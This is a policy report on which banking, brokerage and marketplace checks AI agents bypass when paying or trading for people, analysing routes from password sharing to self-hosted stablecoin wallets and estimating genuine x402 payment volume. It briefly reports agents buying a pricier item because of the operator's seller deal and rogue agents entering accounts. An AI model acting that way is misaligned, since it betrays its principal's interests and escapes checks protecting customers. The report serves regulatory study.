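# Which financial and marketplace safeguards AI agents can bypass, and how regulation can restore them

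## What banks, brokers and marketplaces check, and why the law relies on them

When someone opens a bank account, buys shares or orders goods from a stranger online, a firm usually stands between the two sides, and the law requires it to look into one or both of them. A bank must verify who its customer is. A broker who recommends an investment must ask whether it suits the buyer. An online marketplace must know something about the businesses that sell on its site. In this report, a firm with such a duty is called a regulated intermediary, and each safeguard it carries out is called a check.

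AI agents can now pay, trade and buy for people. Some of these transactions go through firms whose checks assume a human customer, and others involve no such firm. A transaction bypasses a check when it is completed without a safeguard that the usual intermediary would have applied. A bypass can be legal, and it can be unintentional. A reattachment is a legal or technical change that makes the check apply again, at the same firm or at another point.

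### AI agents, stablecoins and wallets

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as paying or trading, for someone who does not approve each step. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the research centre FinRegLab, contrasts agents with earlier AI in finance. Models that screen payments for fraud take in the details of a payment and return a score or a yes or no, and the same details always give the same answer. A chatbot writes text when a person prompts it. An agentic system starts from a goal, splits it into tasks, looks up what it needs, operates other software and acts, perhaps with no human involvement after the first instruction. Quick and colleagues add that people in the market use the term loosely, sometimes for advice chatbots that cannot act.

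*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) classifies software by the authority it holds, even when the underlying model is the same. In wealth management, the software may present information, recommend an allocation, make a portfolio change that a human has approved, or make the change on its own. Only in the last case is no human involved in the individual decision, so any check that depends on a human reading a warning or answering a question no longer works.

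An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Its operator is whoever runs it and can stop it, which may be the principal or a company that sells the service. The operator's interests can differ from the principal's. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty and could have to pay damages. The law cannot discipline software in that way, so it needs to find a person or firm behind it.

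Consumer use of AI agents in regulated finance is recent. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers. Banks had previously kept the technology in the back office. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* reported that in July 2026 Sheldon Mills, an executive director of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expected people to delegate increasingly to AI applications that act for them and thought demand was already emerging.

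An agent can sometimes pay without a bank account. One way is to use a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. Stablecoins are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a holder transfers them by signing an instruction with a secret key. Software can sign as easily as a person can. Many people leave their keys with an exchange, which then works rather like a bank and knows who its customers are. In a self-hosted wallet (official texts also say "unhosted"), only the user holds the keys and can make transfers without going through a firm. Tokens can also be moved by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that acts when certain conditions are met, such as by swapping one token for another at a price set by a formula. It checks only what its programmers wrote it to check.

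*Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) considers stablecoins a plausible way for agents to pay, for example through x402, a protocol with which software pays for online services, because agents may need to pay often, automatically and almost instantly. The paper also stresses that compliance duties still apply when a payment takes a new route. For example, an American may not pay a person under US sanctions by any route. But many duties apply to a type of firm rather than a type of payment, and where no such firm takes part, the prohibition still applies but nobody checks whether the payer has complied. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, lists what markets will need if software is to trade under delegated authority: identity, authorisation, payment, verification, reputation and accountability. Banks, brokers and marketplaces provide most of these today.

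### The main checks

| Check | Who carries it out | What the firm does | Harm it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification, part of "know your customer" (KYC) | Banks, brokers, crypto exchanges | Collects and verifies who a customer is when the account opens | Criminals and impostors holding accounts under false names |
| Transaction monitoring | Banks, payment firms, crypto exchanges | Compares a customer's payments over time with what it would expect of that customer | Money laundering and the financing of terrorism |
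| Suspicious activity reports | The same firms | Reports suspicious transactions to a government unit, without telling the customer | Crimes that investigators would otherwise never see |
| Fraud screening | Banks, card issuers, payment firms | Scores a payment before releasing it, and may hold or refuse it | Theft from the customer, by stolen passwords or by deception |
| Suitability rule | Brokers and investment advisers | Recommends only investments that fit the customer's means and aims | Losses the customer did not understand or cannot bear |
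| Order limits | Brokers that connect customers to an exchange | Tests each order against limits on size and credit before it reaches the exchange | Mistaken or runaway orders that ruin a firm or disrupt a market |
| Seller vetting | Online marketplaces | Verifies who sellers are and removes those who break the rules | Counterfeit, stolen or dangerous goods from sellers nobody can trace |

Who would want to avoid these checks depends on whom they protect. Identification and monitoring protect the public from the customer, so a money launderer gains by avoiding them. A customer gains nothing by losing fraud screening, which protects them from thieves, and may not know it is gone.

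Some checks also come with a remedy if they fail. In Britain, a payment firm must usually refund a consumer whom a fraudster has tricked into sending money. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Someone who pays outside that system gets neither the screening nor the refund.

### Why the law uses private firms

A state that tried to make these checks itself would do it badly, mostly because it would act too late. A bank sees a payment before the money leaves, while the police may hear of it months afterwards. Laidlaw (2010) argues more generally in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that a private firm may have better resources, better information or more authority over the conduct in question than a government.

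The internet strengthened the case for holding intermediaries responsible. *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, by Mann and Seth Belzley, notes that the intermediaries behind a large class of transactions had become easier to identify and could monitor their users more cheaply. Users had also become more anonymous, which made going after them directly less effective. The article concludes that, where control is feasible, responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the least cost, and that this is more often the intermediary online than offline.

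Most of this writing takes its theory from *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986). Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but neither committed nor chiefly profited from. His answer concerned gatekeepers, private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. A dishonest company needs an auditor's signature before it can sell its shares, and a drug dealer needs a bank to take his cash. If the auditor or the banker refuses, the scheme stalls. The law uses that power by penalising gatekeepers who go along, which turns a wrongdoer's business contacts into what Kraakman called "de facto cops on the beat".

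*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) recounts the roles that Kraakman distinguished. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, as a bank does when it files a suspicious activity report. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, as a marketplace does when a seller will not prove its identity. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and steers what they do. A broker who has to judge suitability comes closest to this role, and needs to know far more about the customer than a bouncer would.

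Zittrain also sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought the law should compel gatekeeping:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it.
2. Private firms have little or no incentive of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

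Money laundering through banks shows how the conditions work together. Launderers hide behind other people's names, often abroad, so few of them face a real threat of prison. A bank earns money from their business, so without legal pressure it would look less closely than the public would like. The law gives it a reason to look harder by imposing penalties, such as the fine of about $85 million that HSBC received in 2021 for weak monitoring. The bank already holds the payment records, so it can search them more cheaply than anyone else could. For a long time, launderers with large sums also had to use a bank eventually.

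Bypass defeats the third condition because the gatekeeper no longer has anything decisive to withhold. The loss matters because the crime is still as serious and direct penalties are still as weak. Heavier fines on gatekeepers do not solve the problem. A bank under a stricter duty will search its own accounts harder but still find nothing about money that moves elsewhere, and the added inconvenience may lead more customers to move their money too. This movement of activity from a place where a check applies to one where it does not is called displacement.

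Mann and Belzley judged payment firms especially good gatekeepers because the market was so concentrated that illicit businesses had difficulty moving to a new means of payment. They also warned that peer-to-peer networks, in which users deal directly with one another, make regulation through intermediaries less effective. A stablecoin in a self-hosted wallet is a new means of payment that works peer to peer, so their argument for relying on payment firms is weaker wherever people and agents can readily use one.

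Kraakman wrote about wrongdoers, but several of the checks in the table exist to protect honest customers. For those checks, his condition becomes whether the customer has another route, whatever their reason for taking it. When a customer uses an AI agent, the software may choose the route. Riedl and Desai stress that no principal can spell out every constraint in advance. If someone asks a human assistant to send a document overnight without naming a courier, the law lets the assistant choose one based on what they reasonably understand the principal to want. An AI agent told to pay an invoice as cheaply as possible must make a similar judgment. If it may choose the means of payment, it also determines which checks apply, and a principal who never thought about fraud protection will not have told it to keep any.

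### Three kinds of bypass

Even when a firm remains involved, it may no longer have the information its checks need. When an agent logs in to a customer's bank account, the bank still screens the payment, but it observes the agent's device and behaviour instead of the customer's, and it may not know that an agent is involved. Riedl and Desai note that disclosure matters in the law of agency because the other party has to know who the principal is to decide whether to do business with them.

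A firm with lighter duties can also take the usual firm's place. An investor might leave a financial adviser for a trading app that gives no advice, which is ordinary and legal. The app is licensed and identifies its customers, but because it doesn't recommend shares, it doesn't ask whether they suit the buyer. In shopping, an agent might skip the marketplace and buy from a seller's own website. A payment company still handles the money, but no marketplace has vetted the seller.

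Sometimes no firm stands between the parties. A transfer of stablecoins from one self-hosted wallet to another resembles a cash payment between strangers, except that it can happen at any distance and in any amount. Nobody asks the company that issued the tokens to approve the transfer. Zittrain saw the same thing happen with file sharing. The US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread and use of such software, because the newest networks often had no central service to blame or shut down. He expected the pressure to shift to the people who write the software, whom he considered less palatable gatekeepers.

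The remedy depends on this difference, because requiring banks to collect more information may help a bank that cannot tell an agent from its customer but does nothing about a payment that no bank handles. A transaction can also move from one category to another. A person may buy stablecoins at an exchange that verifies their identity, move them to a self-hosted wallet and let an agent spend them from there. The exchange has completed its identity check, but no firm monitors the later spending.

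### What checks cost

Losing a check is not always harmful. Firms spend money on staff and software to run checks, which leads to fees and delays for customers. An honest person without a passport or a fixed address can fail an identity check, and fraud filters sometimes block genuine payments. Compliance also has fixed costs, which a large bank can spread over millions of accounts but a new competitor cannot, so a rule that protects the public may also shield established firms from competition.

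Kraakman counted the burden on innocent third parties among the costs of gatekeeping. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), an essay about corporate wrongdoing, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where, together with the direct liability of individuals and companies, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would, which is hard to establish. The essay still defends a new form of such liability. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes enlisting firms as enforcers as a promising tool for short-staffed regulators, but warns that a badly designed scheme gives those firms wide, unaccountable authority.

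How much a missing check matters depends partly on the amount at stake and the protections that remain. An agent that pays two cents in stablecoins for a web page bypasses a card issuer's fraud screening, but its principal stands to lose only two cents, and an identity check on the seller would cost more than the page. If the same agent can send the principal's savings by the same route, the transfer skips a check that might have stopped it.

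## How to tell which checks an agent's transaction still passes

An agent's payment can keep one check and lose another, so it rarely helps to ask whether the agent has "gone around the bank". A better method is to take a single check, follow the transaction from the principal to the seller, and ask five questions about the parties on the way:

1. Does anyone on the route see who the principal is?
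2. Does anyone see the whole transaction, meaning who pays whom, how much and for what?
3. Can anyone refuse the transaction or reverse it?
4. Does the law oblige that party to act?
5. Can it compare the transaction with those of other customers?

To stop an illicit payment, one party must be able to both recognise and block it, or the parties that can do each must share what they know. For example, a blockchain analyst may recognise a stolen payment but be unable to stop it, and a bank that could stop a payment may see nothing unusual about it in its own records.

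Checks also differ in the answers they need. To identify a customer, a firm needs a name, a power to refuse and a duty, but no comparison, since it can verify a passport without looking at anyone else's. Fraud screening depends heavily on comparison, because a $200 purchase looks suspicious only when compared with what this customer and others usually do. For seller vetting, the first question should be about the seller instead of the principal.

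The answers put each check in one of four classes:

- Intact: the usual firm still has the information, the power and the duty.
- Blinded: the usual firm still has the power and the duty, but no longer receives information that the check needs.
- Moved to another firm: a different firm on the route now carries out the check.
- Gone: nobody on the route carries it out.

When a check has moved to a new firm, it matters whether the law requires that firm to perform it, because the firm can drop a voluntary check that reduces its sales. A licensed firm's involvement is also little evidence that a check still happens. For example, a trading app that gives no advice has no duty to test suitability, so that check is gone.

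### Signing in as the customer

The simplest way for an agent to make a bank payment needs no cooperation from the bank. The principal gives the agent a username and password and passes on any one-time code the bank sends. The agent logs in to the bank's website, fills in the payment form and submits it. The bank's systems record a login by the customer, whose identity the bank verified when the account opened.

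Most banks' rules require customers to log in to their accounts themselves. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that large US banks were detecting outside agents in customer accounts, usually with the customer's permission and password. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting such agents. The broker Charles Schwab blocks them, and its chief executive said that a single agent might try to log in 30 to 50 times in a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

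An agent's training may restrict the transactions it makes. Quick and colleagues noted that OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent, released in 2025, to refuse bank transfers and to ask for approval before a purchase. OpenAI chose these limits itself, and a customer can pick an agent from a company that chose differently.

### A connection that the bank or broker has authorised

On this route, the customer signs in on the bank's own page and agrees to let a named company's agent connect. The bank then issues a permission for certain actions, which it can cancel. The bank knows that software is acting, for which customer and within what limits.

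Mills found that most US banks allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, much as they already let budgeting apps read an account. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. Hedges writes in *Who Does the Agent Work For?* that ChatGPT users can now connect their accounts and receive guidance based on their balances and transactions. An agent with read-only access can check whether its principal can afford a purchase but cannot pay for it.

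Other firms let connected agents make transactions. According to Cohen, Robinhood announced in May that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval each time, while Schwab lets clients trade through connected AI models but does not let the models move money. Because the firm sets the agent's permissions, it can build its checks into the connection. But if the permissions are too narrow to be useful, some customers may go back to sharing their passwords.

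### A card credential and a signed mandate

When software pays by card, the seller cannot easily tell a reputable agent from a malicious program, and nobody can be sure that the cardholder agreed to that particular purchase.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, helps sellers recognise agents. Visa first vets the agent and gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent uses that key to sign its requests to a shop's website. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the seller's system rebuilds the signed text from the request's details and tests the signature with the agent's public key. A match shows that the request came from that agent and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the principal wanted the goods.

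Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a user's consent in mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised an agent to do. One mandate covers the purchase and another the payment. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login, each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the user's limits, such as a budget. A closed mandate authorises a specific amount for a final basket.

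The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases that the user approves on the spot and purchases that the agent completes alone. Suppose that someone asks an agent to buy a certain pair of headphones for no more than $200 and then goes to bed:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate for the purchase and another for the payment.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the limits to the principal, who signs them. This is a screen that must run on ordinary code, with no language model in between. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
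3. The agent fills a basket, and the seller returns a signed statement of the contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for exactly that basket.
5. The firm that supplies the payment credential compares the payment mandate with the principal's limits before releasing the credential. If a card network is involved, it does the same.
6. The seller compares the basket with the limits in the purchase mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is meant for this basket.

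If the principal is awake, they approve the final basket themselves, and there is no need for open mandates.

Several parties can therefore refuse the purchase, but they see different parts of it. The seller receives the purchase mandate. The credential supplier receives the payment mandate, which identifies the basket only by a hash, a short code computed from the contents that does not reveal them. To protect privacy, the agent must show each party only the limits it needs. Until a dispute brings the two mandates together, the shopping agent may be the only participant that holds both. The mandates then serve as evidence of what the user approved, but the specification leaves it to others to decide how to resolve disputes. AP2 also works with any means of payment, so a signed mandate does not mean that a bank or card company is involved.

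The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, connects a chatbot to a seller's checkout. The shopper confirmed an order inside ChatGPT, and Stripe produced a payment token that only that seller could use, up to a set amount. The seller charged the token and remained responsible for the order. The protocol appeared on September 29, 2025 with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature, which had disappeared by March 4, 2026, according to Forkast. OpenAI said the feature was not flexible enough and that sellers would use their own checkouts. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* adds that apps inside ChatGPT can still take payments, but most sellers with an app appear to send customers to their own websites to pay.

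OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), a customer registers a card and must then confirm the basket, the price and the choice of card for every purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real number. The customer keeps the card's protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. Only adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro with eligible cards can use the wallet.

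Few purchases go through any of these systems so far. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group now writing payment standards there, according to the alliance. In late July, Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, classed AP2 as in early pilots and knew of no verified deployment by an outside company. AP2 is designed to work with Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which handles the rest of a purchase, from finding products to tracking the order. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reported that only 26 sites had adopted that protocol by September. *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in late October and expected the number to double within months. But *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*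 (Hobart-Williams, 2026) found that agents still made few purchases.

A protocol's name is a poor guide to the checks behind it, because new protocols keep appearing and companies join more than one. Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and the software company Sierra announced a Personal Agent Protocol in October, although Stripe and Shopify had already joined a rival protocol run by Visa (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) concluded that there would probably be no single winner. The reader therefore has to find out what each party to a transaction verifies and what it can refuse.

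### Stablecoin wallets, with and without a company

An agent can also pay from a stablecoin wallet that a company holds for the agent's principal. The agent sends an instruction to the company, which signs the transfer and sends the tokens. Where the law treats such companies like crypto exchanges, the company must identify the customer when the account opens. It can refuse an instruction and compare transfers across customers. But it cannot reverse a transfer after the blockchain has recorded it, and it sees the recipient only as an address, often with no name attached.

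With a self-hosted wallet, the agent's own software signs the transfer, and the network accepts any valid signature from an address with enough tokens. Gong contrasts this with conventional finance, where software can become a party to a deal only after account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, and an agreement about who is liable. Blockchain wallets let software transact without such an account. Under the x402 protocol, a service called a facilitator may submit the signed payment to the blockchain, but it need not know who the principal is.

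### The same $200 by five routes

Suppose the $200 headphones are on sale at a large marketplace, where the principal would normally buy them by card. An agent may not be able to buy them there. Amazon, for example, stops agents from buying on its platform, according to Constantin. The agent therefore goes to the seller's own website, which accepts bank transfers, cards and stablecoins.

The agent pays by bank transfer when it signs in as the customer, and by credit card when it uses an authorised connection. The card's issuer has agreed to let the agent buy. The table compares each route with the usual purchase, in which a person pays by card on the marketplace and every check is intact. It omits suitability rules and order limits because they do not apply to headphones.

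| Route | Customer identification | Transaction monitoring | Fraud screening | Refund if the goods are faulty or never arrive | Seller vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in as the customer | Intact | Intact | Blinded | Gone | Partly moved, to the seller's bank |
| Authorised connection | Intact | Intact | Intact at the card issuer, blinded at the seller | Intact | Partly moved, to the seller's payment company |
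| Card credential with signed mandate | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact for eligible disputes | Partly moved, to the seller's payment company |
| Stablecoin wallet held by a company | Moved to the wallet company | Moved to the wallet company | Moved, perhaps only by choice | Gone, unless the wallet company offers one | Gone |
| Self-hosted wallet | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |

When a principal shares a password with an agent, the bank's identification of the principal still holds, because the bank verified the principal's identity when the account opened. Fraud screening fails because it depends on the present session, and an agent looks unfamiliar whether the principal or a thief sent it. If the bank treats every such session as suspicious, it blocks its own customer's purchase, but if it tolerates them, it may also let the thief's agent through.

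An authorised connection gets a split result because two firms screen the same purchase. The card issuer knows it gave the agent permission, but the seller's fraud filter may detect only that a program is operating the checkout, so the seller may cancel an order the issuer has approved.

A dedicated card credential reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that sellers' risk systems still need to learn to recognise legitimate purchases by agents, and it is working with several fraud-screening firms on this. Agents make so few purchases that a screening firm has little record of how an honest agent behaves (the fifth question covers this). The check is intact, but for now it may stop many genuine purchases.

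Paying a shop by bank transfer on the sign-in route gives up the card's dispute process whether a person or an agent makes the payment, although in Britain the refund for fraud victims may remain. But an agent changes how that choice is made. If the seller offers 2% off for bank transfers, an agent told to find the lowest price will give up the card's protection to save $4, and its principal may never learn that there was a choice.

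A bank or payment company takes over only part of a marketplace's seller vetting. It verifies who the seller is but does not inspect the goods. A customer who receives counterfeit headphones has a better chance of tracing the seller than if no firm had identified it, but no marketplace will take the listing down.

A payment from the self-hosted wallet doesn't go through transaction monitoring. Anyone can see the transfer on a public blockchain, but nobody on the route has a duty to look, and the ledger shows addresses without names. Some companies that issue stablecoins can freeze tokens at an address, but they usually do so only after someone reports a problem. If the seller later deposits the $200 at an exchange, the exchange will check the deposit, but its customer is the seller, so it may learn nothing about the principal.

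### Where the procedure misleads

The worst errors come from answering the questions about the account instead of the person or program using it. Suppose a bank customer has shared a password. The bank knows the account holder, sees the payment, can refuse it, has a legal duty to screen it and holds millions of other payments for comparison, so all five answers are yes for the account. But fraud screening may still fail. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell an agent the customer had authorised from one that had gone rogue and got into the account. A useful test is whether the firm would notice if somebody else's agent made the same payment.

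Firms' own statements about agents are inconclusive because a firm can count only the agents it recognises. Schwab's chief executive takes the modest number of blocked logins as a sign that few clients want to hand their passwords to agents. He may be right, but Schwab may also have failed to recognise some agents. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, but it too may have missed some.

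A protocol can also appear to involve more independent checks than it does, so it is safer to count the firms involved than the roles. AP2 distinguishes five roles, including the agent, the seller and the supplier of the payment credential, but one company may fill several or all of them. Instead of the user's signature, the parties that verify a mandate may also accept one from an agent provider on a list they trust, so in the extreme case a company vouches for its own agent.

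A valid mandate protects the principal against an agent that exceeds its limits, but not against one that makes a poor purchase within them. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. If its principal had signed a mandate for eggs with a limit of $40, every party could have verified the mandate correctly and the sale would still have gone through.

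When a transaction has several steps, each one has to be assessed separately. If an agent pays a seller with stablecoins that its principal bought at an exchange, the identification check may still apply to the purchase of the tokens but not to the payment to the seller. A single label for the whole transaction would hide that difference.

The answers also go out of date, sometimes within months. Instant Checkout lasted about five months. ChatGPT Wallet now requires the customer to approve every purchase, but OpenAI expects that users will eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and let the agent buy within them. After that change, the same card, network and seller could handle the payment, and every cell in the card credential's row could stay the same, even though no person would check the basket before payment.

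## How agents pay without a bank, and how much money moves that way

An agent that pays from a self-hosted wallet can avoid every check, so anyone deciding where to restore those checks needs to know how much agents spend this way. Most of the evidence comes from the payment protocol x402, because its payments leave a public record. The US crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. It is named after the code 402, "Payment Required", which web engineers reserved in 1997 for servers to send when a page costs money. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that the idea never caught on because fixed card fees made it unprofitable to sell a page for a few cents.

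### One payment, step by step

Suppose an agent needs the text of a web page. Firecrawl, a company that extracts such text, charges one cent per query, according to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. The agent has a wallet containing USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle.

1. The agent requests the text from the seller's server. The seller could ask who runs the agent, but anti-money-laundering rules generally don't require an ordinary online seller to do so.
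2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent's software could compare the price with a limit or look up the seller's reputation, but only if the principal or operator has set it up to do this.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent from its wallet to that address. A company that held the wallet could refuse to sign, and might have a legal duty to know the principal. With a self-hosted wallet, nobody else takes part in this step.
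4. The seller passes the authorisation to a facilitator, which verifies the signature and the wallet's balance, submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The facilitator could compare both addresses with a sanctions list first. Whether it must do so depends on how the law classifies it.
5. The seller delivers the text, sometimes before the blockchain has recorded the payment. The agent could inspect what it receives, but nobody has a duty to confirm that anything arrived.

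In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that there is no review between the agent signing a payment and the facilitator submitting it. The process therefore has no step for a confirmation screen or a temporary hold.

It is debatable whether a facilitator must carry out checks against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards in this area, places most duties on intermediaries. According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), a business that transfers tokens on behalf of others must carry out checks, while one that supplies only ancillary products, such as self-hosted wallets, does not have to. A facilitator could argue that it is ancillary because it never holds the money and cannot change the amount or the recipient, but a regulator could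 reply that its whole business is submitting other people's transfers.

Even a facilitator that checks addresses may not be able to stop a payment. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) notes that under x402's "exact" payment scheme, anyone who holds a payment authorisation can submit it. If one facilitator refuses, the seller can try another.

Circle, which issues USDC, has more power because a stablecoin's issuer can often freeze tokens. Hodge found that USDC accounted for 99.6% of the value paid through x402, so Circle could in principle block nearly all of these payments. But issuing a token does not by itself bring a company under FATF's rules. Issuers typically identify only the customers who buy or redeem tokens directly with them, and an agent's principal need not be among them.

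Buyers are least protected at delivery. *A402* (2026) criticises x402 because facilitators submit payments without verifying that the seller has done the work. A firm can add this protection by holding the buyer's money in escrow. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a checkout on one blockchain that does this and accepts the same kind of signed authorisation as x402. In August 2026 buyers authorised 168,506 payments through it, and 70 ended in a refund. Buyers get this protection only if the seller has chosen such a checkout.

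### Finding the payments

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, set out to count every x402 payment on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, over the 280 days from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. These payments are hard to identify because the request and the 402 reply travel over the ordinary web and leave no trace on the blockchain. The blockchain shows only a marker that the USDC contract writes whenever it carries out a signed authorisation, and services unrelated to x402 use such authorisations too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public registry of AI agents, faced the same problem and treated its count of these payments as an upper bound.

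Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million markers on Base, for transfers worth $772 million. They also counted all USDC transfers from any address that had ever submitted such an authorisation, which gave $42.3 billion, mostly from unrelated business. They settled on counting only transfers that carried the marker and were submitted by a known facilitator, which left 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. They identified facilitators by combining two independently maintained lists, which agreed on 29 of 30 names.

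The stricter rule removed less than 3% of the marked payments but 94% of their total value. A dollar total for x402 therefore means little unless its author explains the counting rule. Solana, another blockchain, has no such marker. Under a looser rule, there were another 49.5 million payments there, worth $9.0 million, which Ling and colleagues kept separate.

### Why the usual tests for fake trading fail

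Some of these payments may exist only to make a service look busy. Public indexes rank services by their number of payments, and some crypto token promoters cite payment counts as a sign of success. Inflating the count is also cheap, because the facilitator pays the network fee and a sender who pays its own wallet gets the money back. Ling and colleagues estimated the network fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000, or about $143,000 by a second method.

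The usual signs of fake trades on an exchange can also appear in genuine payments by AI agents. Investigators usually look for automated activity, such as trades in identical amounts at regular intervals, day and night. But genuine agents are automated too, and one may send thousands of identical payments to a data service that charges a tenth of a cent per query. Another usual sign is a group of wallets funded from one source, but a company that runs agents for many customers may fund all their wallets from one account. Exchange investigators can also study prices and orders, which simple transfers don't have.

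One test that still works is to trace whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control. Ling and colleagues traced where wallets got their funds and where recipients sent the money they received, then grouped linked wallets into clusters. They sorted each payment by the positions of its payer and recipient.

| Category | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
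|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or all the money stays inside a closed cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer belongs to no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

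Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster belonged to an operator called lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address. The address received $415,765, of which 98.34% went back to the funder. Because the remaining $6,917 went elsewhere, Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal instead of fictitious.

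An "internal" transfer can reflect a real purchase, for example if a company holds wallets for its customers and records their purchases as transfers between addresses it controls. Ling and colleagues make no claim about an operator's intentions or its business outside the blockchain. They compare these transfers to a payment processor's internal bookkeeping, which nobody would count as sales.

Ling and colleagues sorted the payments by inferring which wallets belong together, and the evidence is weaker for some clusters than for others. Fictitious and internal payments together make up 84.98% of the number of payments. That share would fall to 72.38% if the wallets in every internal cluster linked only by a shared funder turned out to be independent. The timing of payments gives some separate support for the sorting. Wallets that paid services in Coinbase's public catalogue and could not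 be linked to any operator tended to follow a daily rhythm, as if people were giving them work, while fictitious and internal wallets paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock.

### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

From this sorting, Ling and colleagues conclude that independent payments on Base were worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million over the 280 days. The upper figure is more than 100 times the lower because the two measure different things.

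The upper figure includes all internal and unattributed money, because the blockchain does not prove that any of it is fictitious. It is correct only if every internal cluster serves real customers and every unattributed recipient is a real seller. The lower figure includes only unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue. The two figures differ by about $20.1 million. About $7.4 million of that is internal, and the other $12.6 million went to addresses outside the catalogue, which may belong to private services that agents really use or be ordinary wallets whose owners sold nothing.

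The lower figure is especially uncertain because it leaves out any seller that never registered in the catalogue, however many customers that seller has. The catalogue's 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 different payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. The lower figure could also be too high, since a seller might have paid itself through wallets that Ling and colleagues failed to link.

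Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range by training a statistical model on payers that human reviewers had labelled. The model classed 87.82% of the payers in the unattributed group as behaving like manufactured traffic. But it relied on features such as the number and size of payments, which are poor evidence of manufactured traffic when honest agents also behave like scripts. They acknowledge this and leave the result out of their bounds. A better estimate would need records from outside the blockchain, such as proof that a seller delivered something.

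### Other counts

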